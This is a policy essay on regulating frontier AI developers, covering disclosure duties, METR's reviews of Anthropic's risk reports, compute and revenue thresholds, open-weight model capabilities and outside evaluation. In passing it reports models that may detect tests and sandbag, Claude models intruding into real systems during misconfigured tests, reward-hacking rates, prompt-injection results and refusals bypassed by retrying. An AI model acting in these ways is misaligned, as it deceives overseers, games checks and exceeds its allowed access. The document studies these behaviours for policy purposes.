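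This reasoning supports a duty to disclose. Frontier AI proposals usually also require the developer to give outsiders access to its models and records, to run tests, and to pay for the work. The developer's private information is a much stronger reason for some of these duties than for others.

Even the duty to disclose has exceptions, since some information is a legitimate trade secret and some would help an attacker. ZwillGen explains that SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic sensibly suggests that companies disclose enough for a reader of their public risk reports to be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone who has seen everything.

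A duty to give outsiders access depends more on what information the developer controls than on what it knows. Access matters when outsiders have no reason to take the developer's word, or when the developer has never checked for risks itself. Under Anthropic's framework, an evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report, the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to questions. A developer can owe this access without knowing anything alarming, just as a restaurant must admit a health inspector even if the owner believes the kitchen is clean.

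The duty to test needs a different premise, because testing produces information that the developer does not yet have. The usual argument is that the developer can get this information most easily, because its staff already know the system, have a version without safeguards and can start testing before release. This is true of most tests, but not of those that need classified information about weapons.

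Developers' private information is almost no reason to require them to pay. A witness to a car crash should tell the police what happened, but nobody expects the witness to fund the investigation. The arguments from profit and from ability to pay do not depend on what developers know.

### Every developer knows its own model best

Developers of every size know things about their models that regulators do not, so if private information alone justified a duty to report, even a student who fine-tunes a small model would have to report to the state. To exempt small developers, supporters of the argument must also claim that the information that matters is concentrated at the frontier.

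The gap between what developers and regulators know is probably widest for the most capable models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that most research happens inside the frontier laboratories, so outsiders struggle to judge how fast it is moving. If a new model performs about as well as one that researchers have studied for two years, they can make a reasonable guess about its dangers before anyone tests it. They can't do this for the most capable model, because no comparable model came before it. What its developer learns this year may also apply to other companies' models next year, so one disclosure can help people anticipate dangers in many later systems.

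These points justify limiting the rules to developers of frontier models, as the compute threshold in the state laws tries to do, but they do little to justify the revenue threshold. The laboratory in the earlier comparison has no revenue, but it knows as much about its frontier model as the incumbent knows about its own. Yet the state laws require only the incumbent to publish summaries of its risk assessments.

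A supporter could answer that companies with more revenue can buy more computing power, run more agents internally, and so have more to disclose. That is probably true on average. But a legislator who cares about internal use could measure it directly, for example by the computing power a company devotes to its own agents.

Small developers can also hold important information. If someone steals the weights of a frontier model, the public needs to know about the theft regardless of the developer's size. The state laws therefore require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents.

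Concentration at the frontier also makes publication riskier, because the facts that reveal most about a danger may help competitors build the same thing. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who was expressing personal views, accepts that evaluators will have to work around some redactions. But she also observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies learn about each other's work mainly through what they publish. Cotra wants them to copy each other's safety practices this way, while McCandlish worries that they would copy methods for making faster progress. Both could happen, so a regulator may need to read some material in confidence. In California, large developers already send summaries of their risk assessments for internally used models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which does not publish them.

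### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In 2026 METR had several chances to compare what Anthropic told the public with what it knew. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, has a public version and a fuller internal one. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning from models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, was low. The three researchers worked only from the internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept all its conclusions.

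Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They thought so mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

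The withheld examples did not overturn the verdict, but they would matter to a regulator. If today's risk is low mostly because the models are not capable enough to do great harm, monitoring becomes more important with each new model. A reader of only the public version would have overestimated how much protection would remain once more capable models arrived.

METR had much more access for its next study. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. They found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and attributed most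 of it to help from AI.

Anthropic's own account in August had been more reassuring. In its public report, the company conceded that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was therefore defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close Anthropic thought it was to a factor of 2. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

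The difference could have mattered in practice, because Anthropic sets itself an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. By the standard in Anthropic's framework, the public report did reasonably well on the overall level of risk but badly on the speed of research.

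Readers cannot fully check METR's conclusions either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. McCandlish defended the redactions as commercially necessary and as a way to avoid showing others how to go faster, but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones complained that the report "is missing too much". Access had let METR learn more of what Anthropic knew, but the public still had to trust METR's judgement.

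An earlier review had a different outcome because it concerned a model that people could use. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff, and METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. Outsiders could use such evidence to make up for a weak report on a released model, but not for Models 2, 3 and 4.

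All these reviews concern one company, Anthropic, which invited the scrutiny. Other developers may withhold more than Anthropic does, or less, and a company with something to hide is unlikely to invite METR in for 11 weeks.

### What companies publish

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) gives a broader but less detailed picture. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT check how many of 100 kinds of information each company discloses about its main general-purpose model. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 13 companies scored an average of 41, which was 17 points lower than the year before but 4 points higher than in 2023.

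The fall in the average score exaggerates how much companies changed, because the researchers had added new indicators, made several old ones stricter and scored four companies for the first time, among them DeepSeek and xAI. The low average itself is more informative. When it announced the results, Stanford University (2025) singled out training data and environmental impact as subjects on which companies reveal too little. Outsiders can hardly recover information about training data by testing.

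Transparency does not seem to depend on a developer's size. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies prepared their own reports for the Index, including the start-ups AI21 Labs and Writer as well as Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. The researchers had to compile the reports for Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and three others. IBM had the highest score, although it does not build the most capable models. A small company can evidently fill in a long questionnaire about its model, so the cost argument is weaker for disclosure than for any other duty.

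The Index is limited as evidence about catastrophic risk because many of its indicators concern other matters, and it gives credit for publishing information without checking whether it is true. It is also not fully independent of the California Report, which criticizes systemic opacity in the industry. Bommasani was a lead writer of that report and co-wrote *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

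California passed SB 53 to make some of these disclosures compulsory. Just over a year later, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, assessed how the state was carrying it out. The study describes the law as an answer to a dilemma, since legislators who act too early may lock in poor rules and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore has companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, and it gives officials powers to check their claims.

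After a year, the first half of this design seems better supported than the second. New York and Illinois have copied much of the law, and Singer and colleagues consider it a critical first step. But they conclude that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and assessing companies, and make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. They also consider some basic questions unsettled, such as how detailed a company's published framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. Meanwhile, real incidents have begun to occur, with models exploiting previously unknown software flaws and entering outside databases without permission.

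Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The law also holds each company to commitments it writes itself, so a developer can limit its obligations by promising less. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin accuses Anthropic of taking advantage of this. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" for California, which Calvin says is weaker than the company's voluntary policy and contains nothing binding about internal use of models. In an exchange that appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the document as necessary for flexibility.

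If Calvin is right, the year's most revealing disclosures were voluntary. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) follows the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy and includes a section on changes to that policy's approach to redaction. A company can change a voluntary policy again when disclosure becomes inconvenient. Published safety frameworks are nevertheless becoming the standard approach in American state bills and abroad, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, so other governments are likely to face the same problem.

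### What developers do not know

Developers often do not know the important facts themselves, though the argument so far has assumed that they do and merely keep them private. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, so the company relies on more limited tests and on observing the model in use. OpenAI compared the two and found that models that often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. It found this somewhat surprising, because people tend to assume that a model behaves better when it knows someone is watching. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in practice, so the tests helped to rank models even though they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

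Anthropic has similar doubts. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company acknowledges in its risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might deliberately do badly on it, whether or not someone had instructed it to. The developer would then report a falsely reassuring result in good faith.

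Sometimes a company has the evidence but has not read it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had configured the tests wrongly, leaving the models connected to the internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

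The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

For about seven months, Anthropic held a record of its model breaking into someone else's system without knowing it had one. A duty to report would not have helped during that time. Under Anthropic's proposal, for instance, a developer would have to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it or learning facts that should make the developer suspect it. The outside evaluator's request did help, but only by accident.

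A very large company may know a smaller share of what its models do than a start-up does, because it has far more transcripts to read. But it is also better equipped to read them, since few start-ups could pay a frontier model to review 9.2 million records. Size therefore does not determine which developers know most about their own systems. Large developers clearly have more unread evidence and more capacity to go through it, which is a better argument for requiring them to investigate than for relying on what they choose to report.

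### When ignorance pays

A company may also prefer not to find out whether its model has dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that thresholds based on those capabilities reward such a company, and a simple example shows how large the reward can be.

Suppose a law requires extra security and audits, costing $20 million a year, of any developer that finds its model can help a novice make a biological weapon. A thorough test costs $1 million, and the developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it would find this ability. The expected cost of testing is therefore $1 million plus 30 per cent of $20 million, or $7 million. Not testing costs nothing. The developer could also run a superficial $100,000 test that detects the ability, where it exists, only one time in ten. That test has an expected cost of $700,000 and lets the company announce that it has tested its model.

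The table compares this law with one that imposes the same extra duties on every developer above a compute or spending threshold. Costs are for the first year, in millions of dollars.

| When the extra duties apply | No test | Superficial test | Thorough test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only after a dangerous finding | 0 | 0.7 | 7 |
| To every developer above the threshold | 20 | 20.1 | 21 |

Under the first law, a thorough test costs the developer 6.3 million dollars more than a superficial one. Under the second, it costs 0.9 million more, the difference in price between the tests. The second law still gives the company no financial reason to test, but it no longer punishes it for testing well. It also charges 20 million dollars to developers whose models turn out to be harmless, which is a drawback of Ball and Ramakrishnan's solution.

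The proposed regular reports do not completely remove the incentive to avoid looking for dangers, because a company that finds nothing has nothing to report. Bad news can delay a release, frighten customers and supply evidence for a lawsuit, regardless of why the law covers the company. A ban on false statements, like the one in Illinois, does not help much, because a developer that has never looked for a danger can truthfully say that it knows of none.

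Companies also have reasons to look for problems, since they want to avoid disasters and lawsuits, and many of their employees care about safety. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts voluntarily. But disclosing what it found gave its critics material, and a rival that had searched less carefully would have had less to disclose. A law can change these incentives by requiring particular tests on a fixed schedule and punishing developers that fail to run them, as Anthropic's framework proposes. It then matters who designs the tests, because a developer that would rather find nothing can satisfy the law with a superficial version.

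### The case for outside assessment

The California Report favors using the industry's knowledge without relying on its word. In the history of consumer products and energy, Bommasani and colleagues find that companies' expertise was valuable but that independent checks on their safety claims were necessary. Tobacco companies, for example, had evidence that smoking causes cancer and spent years publicly casting doubt on it. A rule that only asked them to publish their views on the safety of cigarettes would have achieved very little.

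The report recommends several measures, each addressing a different gap in information. Whistleblower protections bring out facts that a company conceals. Outside evaluators can look for dangers that the company has missed or avoided examining. Reports of harm after release can reveal problems that neither the company nor the evaluators predicted. Singer and colleagues took the phrase "trust but verify" from this earlier report, and they say California still has to build the verification part.

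Bommasani and colleagues would also give outside evaluators a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for testing models in good faith. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get past safeguards, so a researcher who finds a serious weakness may lose access to the model or face a legal threat. A safe harbour places almost no burden on developers, so there is little reason to limit it to large companies. However, it helps only with what outsiders can access, so it would not have let anyone examine Anthropic's unreleased models.

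Evaluators need the company's permission for those. Mother Jones reports that METR's access still depends on company policy, and that critics doubt whether an organisation that relies on Anthropic's cooperation can act as a check on the company. Anthropic has said that it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. That is much more than Jurkovic and colleagues had in October, but the company could withdraw it after an unwelcome report. A legal duty to give access would remove that threat, whoever paid the evaluator.

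Cotra adds that evaluators should publish their evidence wherever possible, not just their verdicts. Other scientists could then judge whether an investigation was thorough, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring a lenient evaluator. Where evidence has to stay secret, a regulator with the power to read it could do some of this checking. For example, a government office could have been allowed to read METR's most informative evidence even though Anthropic's redactions kept it from competitors and the public.

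Such an office would need staff who understand what they are reading, and few people do. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-wrote it, has joined Anthropic, and Ramakrishnan's co-author Dean Ball, who advised on the study, is now at OpenAI.

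## Dangerous models from small developers

A regulator with full access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's records would still learn little about a dangerous model built by a small company. Rules that bind only large developers therefore depend on the premise that risk grows with a developer's size. Critics of the state laws reject that premise, and recent progress in cheap and freely available models gives them some support.

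### The objection to the revenue threshold

Neil Chilson objects to SB 53 on the grounds that a frontier model from a lean start-up is as risky as one from a large company. In *More on SB 53*, he adds that revenue thresholds can favour large buyers that outsource the regulated activity to small, exempt firms. For example, a bank that wanted a frontier model without the heavier duties might pay a start-up to train and own one. The state laws combine the revenue of companies under common control, but a customer does not normally control its supplier, so the bank's revenue would not normally count towards the start-up's threshold.

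California's legislators partly agreed, since their findings warn about smaller companies' future models and add that the state may then need more legislation. Chilson takes this as a near-admission that the exemption is provisional, and advises firms that rely on it to plan for its end. But waiting is risky, because a developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon and a legislature usually needs months to pass a law.

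The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, makes a similar complaint in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). The paper argues that small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models with capabilities similar to those of large developers' models. It adds that the bills ignored the many companies that modify models after release, which may make the models less safe.

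If CCIA is right about small developers, the obvious remedy is to cover them too. The association instead joined a letter opposing the California bill and asked New York's governor to veto that state's bill. CCIA's members would gain from weaker rules for large companies, which is a reason to examine its argument carefully but does not make it wrong.

Anyone who defends the revenue threshold purely as a measure of risk has no good reply to Chilson's objection. How much the objection matters in practice depends on how easily a company with little revenue can build a dangerous model, and on whether that model would exceed the compute threshold.

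### How a company with little revenue gets a capable model

Investors can pay for training long before a developer has many customers. Z.ai, the Chinese company that builds the GLM models, reported revenue of 312 million yuan (about 43 million dollars) for 2024 in the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing. That is less than an eleventh of the 500 million dollar revenue threshold in the state laws. Its rival DeepSeek has reportedly raised more than 7 billion dollars, and Moonshot AI about 2 billion, according to Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026). Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10^26 operations costs 70 million dollars, so 2 billion would pay for about 28 such runs.

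Better designs also let a developer reach a given ability with less computing. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion of them for each token it processes. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. Assuming Z.ai trained the model on 50 trillion tokens, the run took about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A model that used all 744 billion parameters for every token would have needed about 2.2 × 10^26 operations to train on the same text.

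On that estimate, GLM-5.2 used roughly an eighth of the compute in the American threshold. Reinforcement learning would raise the figure, but it would have to raise it about eightfold to make Z.ai a frontier developer under the state laws. The compute threshold would therefore exempt Z.ai whatever its revenue. Yet AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found GLM-5.2 about as good at short hacking tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier.

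Distillation from a stronger model also reduces the compute needed for training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, report experiments in which distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute. They also cite MiniMA, a small model distilled from one of Meta's Llama models with a fiftieth of the compute. Developers can distil a model without its owner's consent. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts to train their own models.

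New York's legislators removed the RAISE Act's provision on distilled models in March 2026, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. None of the three state laws now covers a model because of the abilities of the model it learned from. Suppose a start-up uses 2 × 10^25 operations to distill a model that would have taken 2 × 10^26 to train from scratch. None of the three laws would cover the start-up, though all of them would cover a competitor that trained an equally capable model from scratch.

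The cheapest way for a small developer to make a dangerous model is to fine-tune one whose weights someone else has published. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning usually costs less than 1 per cent as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. For a model that cost 100 million dollars to train, fine-tuning would usually cost less than a million dollars, and sometimes less than ten thousand. Fine-tuning rarely creates new general abilities, but it can greatly improve a model at a narrow task, and anyone with the weights can often use it to undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

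The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reports that Russian hackers have already adapted and retrained open models to suit their intelligence needs instead of building their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. A hostile intelligence service will not file a transparency report with California, whatever the law's threshold. A legal duty could help only if it applied to the original developer before it published the weights.

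A developer can also make up for limited training by running a model for longer on each question. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computing per answer can usually replace about 99 per cent of the training compute. This would be too expensive for a company that serves millions of customers at low prices, but it might suit an attacker who needs only one working program.

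### How far open-weight models trail the leaders

The best open-weight models matter here even when a large company builds them, because a small developer can start from them. Several groups have measured how far these models trail the best closed ones.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes each open model's score on a general index and finds the date when a publicly available proprietary model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, makes a similar comparison with its own index. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, which publishes Firefox and campaigns for open models, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. AISI tested hacking with 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, and Barry used an index of hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind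 on cyber*.

| Measurement | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka: general ability, best model (Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka: general ability, best American model (Amazon Ergo) | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI: general ability, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla: length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI: hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
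| Barry: hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures are close enough to support a rough estimate of three to seven months. For most of 2025, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking, so on its tests the gap has narrowed. Part of any lag depends on release dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows each day until a better open model appears.

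Other evidence suggests that the real gap is wider. Raschka points out that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers can prepare a model for a test whose questions they have seen. AISI's setup probably overstated the gap slightly, since its staff did not try to get the best performance from each open model.

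Most people who download the best open model cannot run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists at least 64 specialised chips for serving it. On the general index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading open model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on consumer hardware caught up with frontier performance within a year.

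Attackers can also rent access to models they lack the hardware to run. AISI put the cost of one long attempt to break into a simulated network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. The need for expensive hardware therefore does little to stop attackers, but it may make them easier to catch, because a company that hosts a model can watch how customers use it.

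### What attackers do with cheap models

In November 2026 the NCSC issued guidance on a surge of automated attacks. Criminals had adopted ARTEX and similar frameworks, which began as legitimate tools that used a group of AI agents to test a network's defences. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, attackers often combined them with open models or with illegally resold access to other companies' models. The security firm Infrawatch had found such frameworks on 8,105 machines.

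The attacks were cheap and numerous but unsophisticated. They mostly exploited default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, and the NCSC saw no use of new software flaws. This is good evidence that cheap models help criminals, but weak evidence that small developers' models pose catastrophic risk as the state laws define it. It is also unclear how many of the attacks used open models, since resold access may be to a large company's closed model.

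Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the organisation's research, includes a more worrying result. When the makers of Firefox repair a security flaw, the repair becomes public before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about 1,000 dollars each. The attacks would have needed only one click from the victim. An open-weight model from a company with modest revenue can evidently do skilled and harmful work, even if nobody has yet used it to cause a disaster.

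Evidence from actual crimes still favours the focus on large developers. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, reports that most documented criminal use up to September 2026 involved closed models, which the frontier companies run on their own servers. But this record probably understates criminal use of open models. OpenAI and Anthropic can watch their users and publish reports on those who break the rules, while nobody can do this for a criminal who runs a private copy of an open model.

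All of these measurements concern hacking. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its tests, so the measurements don't show how soon a cheap model could help a novice make a pathogen.

### Behaviour varies among large developers

Risk also depends on how a model behaves. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker of 17 safety benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Gray Swan pays for these public evaluations itself and keeps control of the findings, though it also does private work for AI laboratories (Gray Swan, 2026).

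The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had published its own test, CheatBench, two months earlier. The table combines the CheatBench results reported in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* with the Gray Swan results reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Developer | Cheating rate, Gray Swan | Cheating rate, CheatBench |
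|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | – |
| Anthropic | 4.1% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Meta | – | 39% (Muse Spark 1.3) |
| xAI | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 78% (Grok) |
| Google | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 75% (Gemini) |
| DeepSeek | – | 75% |

A large budget does not guarantee a well-behaved model. Google is far richer than Anthropic, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about 15 times as often as Claude Opus 5.5 in Gray Swan's test. A company can also do badly on one test and well on another. Google's newest models were the hardest to manipulate with instructions hidden in a web page or document. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent of the time against an open model from Nvidia, which had helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the benchmarks.

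Neither test shows how small developers compare with large ones, because the published results include no university or ten-person start-up. Z.ai and Moonshot, whose models were among the worst cheaters, are well-funded companies. Gray Swan found open-weight models generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, possibly because their developers did less safety training. Nvidia's result shows that a wealthy company can also do too little of it.

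TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice to aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, since agents get many chances to cheat each day. If an agent had 50 chances a day and behaved as it did in the tests, it would cheat about once every two and a half days at a rate of 0.8 per cent, and about 31 times a day at 62.8 per cent.

However, a model's cheating rate is a poor guide to the damage it could do if misused. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of all the models in Gray Swan's test, yet it is also one of the two models that broke into AISI's Zero Energy network. A regulator therefore has to assess capability and behaviour separately, and a developer's revenue doesn't measure either well.

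### The case for separate rules at the frontier

One objection is that rules for large companies miss dangerous models developed elsewhere. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the companies at the frontier would still create distinctive risks, and that society would need special rules to understand them.

They think some of these risks may differ in kind. For example, a very capable agent might deceive its developers during training, which a weaker model could not do effectively. Other risks may differ in degree, as when a model can carry out many steps of a dangerous project by itself instead of only answering questions about it.

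Recent hacking tests support the claim about degree. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, a network that both Astra models reliably broke into. A model a few months behind can therefore fail every time at something newer models do reliably. However, the NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

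A government can also learn a good deal about what small developers will soon be able to do by testing large developers' models. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, one of them will match the December results between April and July 2027. AISI describes this gap as a short window for defenders to prepare, though it does not claim to know whether later open models will repeat the latest jumps.

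This is a good argument for frontier rules, but it does not show that they are enough. Defenders learn from the warning which abilities are coming, but the next developer to reach them might not add safeguards, protect its weights from theft, or even test its model before release.

To argue for regulating the whole company, Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine one with two models, a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. Either might be fairly safe alone, but the combination is not. But the two models could just as well come from different developers. A customer could rent the agent from a large company and download the biology model from a small one, and the large company's safety framework might not cover the pair.

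Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for the many systems behind the frontier, and they offer only tentative ideas. If a manageable number of firms built the dangerous ones, separate rules could cover those firms, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that the number would stay manageable for long. Governments might then consider strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models, but such limits would threaten personal liberty and probably fail without close international cooperation.

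Their reply therefore supports heavier duties for companies at the frontier, but it gives no reason to exempt a small developer that is also at the frontier. It also leaves developers just behind the frontier without rules designed for them.

### What could close the gap

Extending the full duties to every developer above 10^26 operations would directly answer Chilson's argument. It would change little at first, because most cheap ways to build a capable model use less compute than that, but it would matter more later. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of the developers will have little revenue, and many of the models will by then be well behind the frontier.

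Adding a spending test to the revenue test would cover laboratories funded by investors rather than revenue, provided that meeting either test is enough to bring a developer under the law. But if the law also keeps the compute threshold, it would not cover a company that trains an efficient model with 10^25 operations. If the law drops the compute threshold and sets the spending line at a billion dollars, it still would not cover anyone who distils or fine-tunes a model cheaply.

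Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators, when counting compute, allow for a saving of up to ten times if a developer has reused an existing model. A distilled model that took 1.2 × 10^25 operations would then count as 1.2 × 10^26. For fine-tuning, they would count the extra compute only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, which they estimate is about the smallest increase that reliably improves a model. This would leave alone the tens of thousands of hobbyists and small firms that make minor changes to open models.

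Both repairs have weaknesses. The savings from distillation range from 60 to 98 per cent in Pistillo and Villalobos's examples, so any single multiplier will often be wrong. A developer that had secretly copied a rival's model would also be unlikely to report it. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less than 15 per cent of the original compute.

#### Testing for capability

Only a legal test based on capability could cover a dangerous model regardless of how its developer made it. Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of AISI, to define frontier models by the capabilities that create risks and to update the definition as the technology advances. The EU's definition of "high-impact capabilities" already refers to the most advanced models instead of a fixed figure.

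However, a definition that moves with the frontier would keep the category small, as Maldonado wants, by dropping older models that may still be dangerous. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen does not become harmless because a newer model can do it faster. To protect the public from small developers' models, the law would need a fixed standard of danger that still applied after the leading developers had passed it. More developers would meet that standard every year, which is the burden Maldonado hopes to avoid.

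Rules that depend on a model's capabilities also give developers a reason not to test for them. Even so, Ball and Ramakrishnan allow in a footnote that special rules might apply to a developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities, if legislators wrote them cautiously. A government could weaken the incentive to avoid testing by running a short screening test itself and asking for a full evaluation only when the result was worrying.

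Such screening might cost little per model once the tests exist. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI spent $6.12 a task on GLM-5.2 and $15.17 on Claude Opus 4.6. If each of AISI's 70 short hacking tasks cost $6.12, five attempts at each would cost about $2,100. Harder tasks would cost more, and tests in biology would need their own experts, but a public agency would pay to design each test only once. So a small developer's inability to pay for a full evaluation is no reason to exempt its model from screening.

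The agency would have to test an open-weight model before its release. AISI emphasises that once the weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw them, monitor users or reliably repair the safeguards. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, for instance, it got past the model's occasional refusals by asking again. A state would also struggle to enforce a duty to submit models before release, because several of the leading open-weight developers are in China.

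#### Basic duties and wider resilience

The basic duties in the state laws are useful but modest. Legislators could require developers just below the compute threshold to report incidents too. This would add little burden, since a company with no incidents would have nothing to report. It would help a government learn about a theft or a dangerous failure sooner, but would not prevent one. The threat of a lawsuit also does little to deter a developer with few assets.

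Ball and Ramakrishnan's most practical suggestion is to make society harder to harm. They would support massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure, including by using frontier models for defence. These defences work against models from any developer in any country, whether or not the models have safeguards. The suggestion also fits the NCSC's evidence, because an attacker who relies on leaked passwords fails against an organisation that has changed them.

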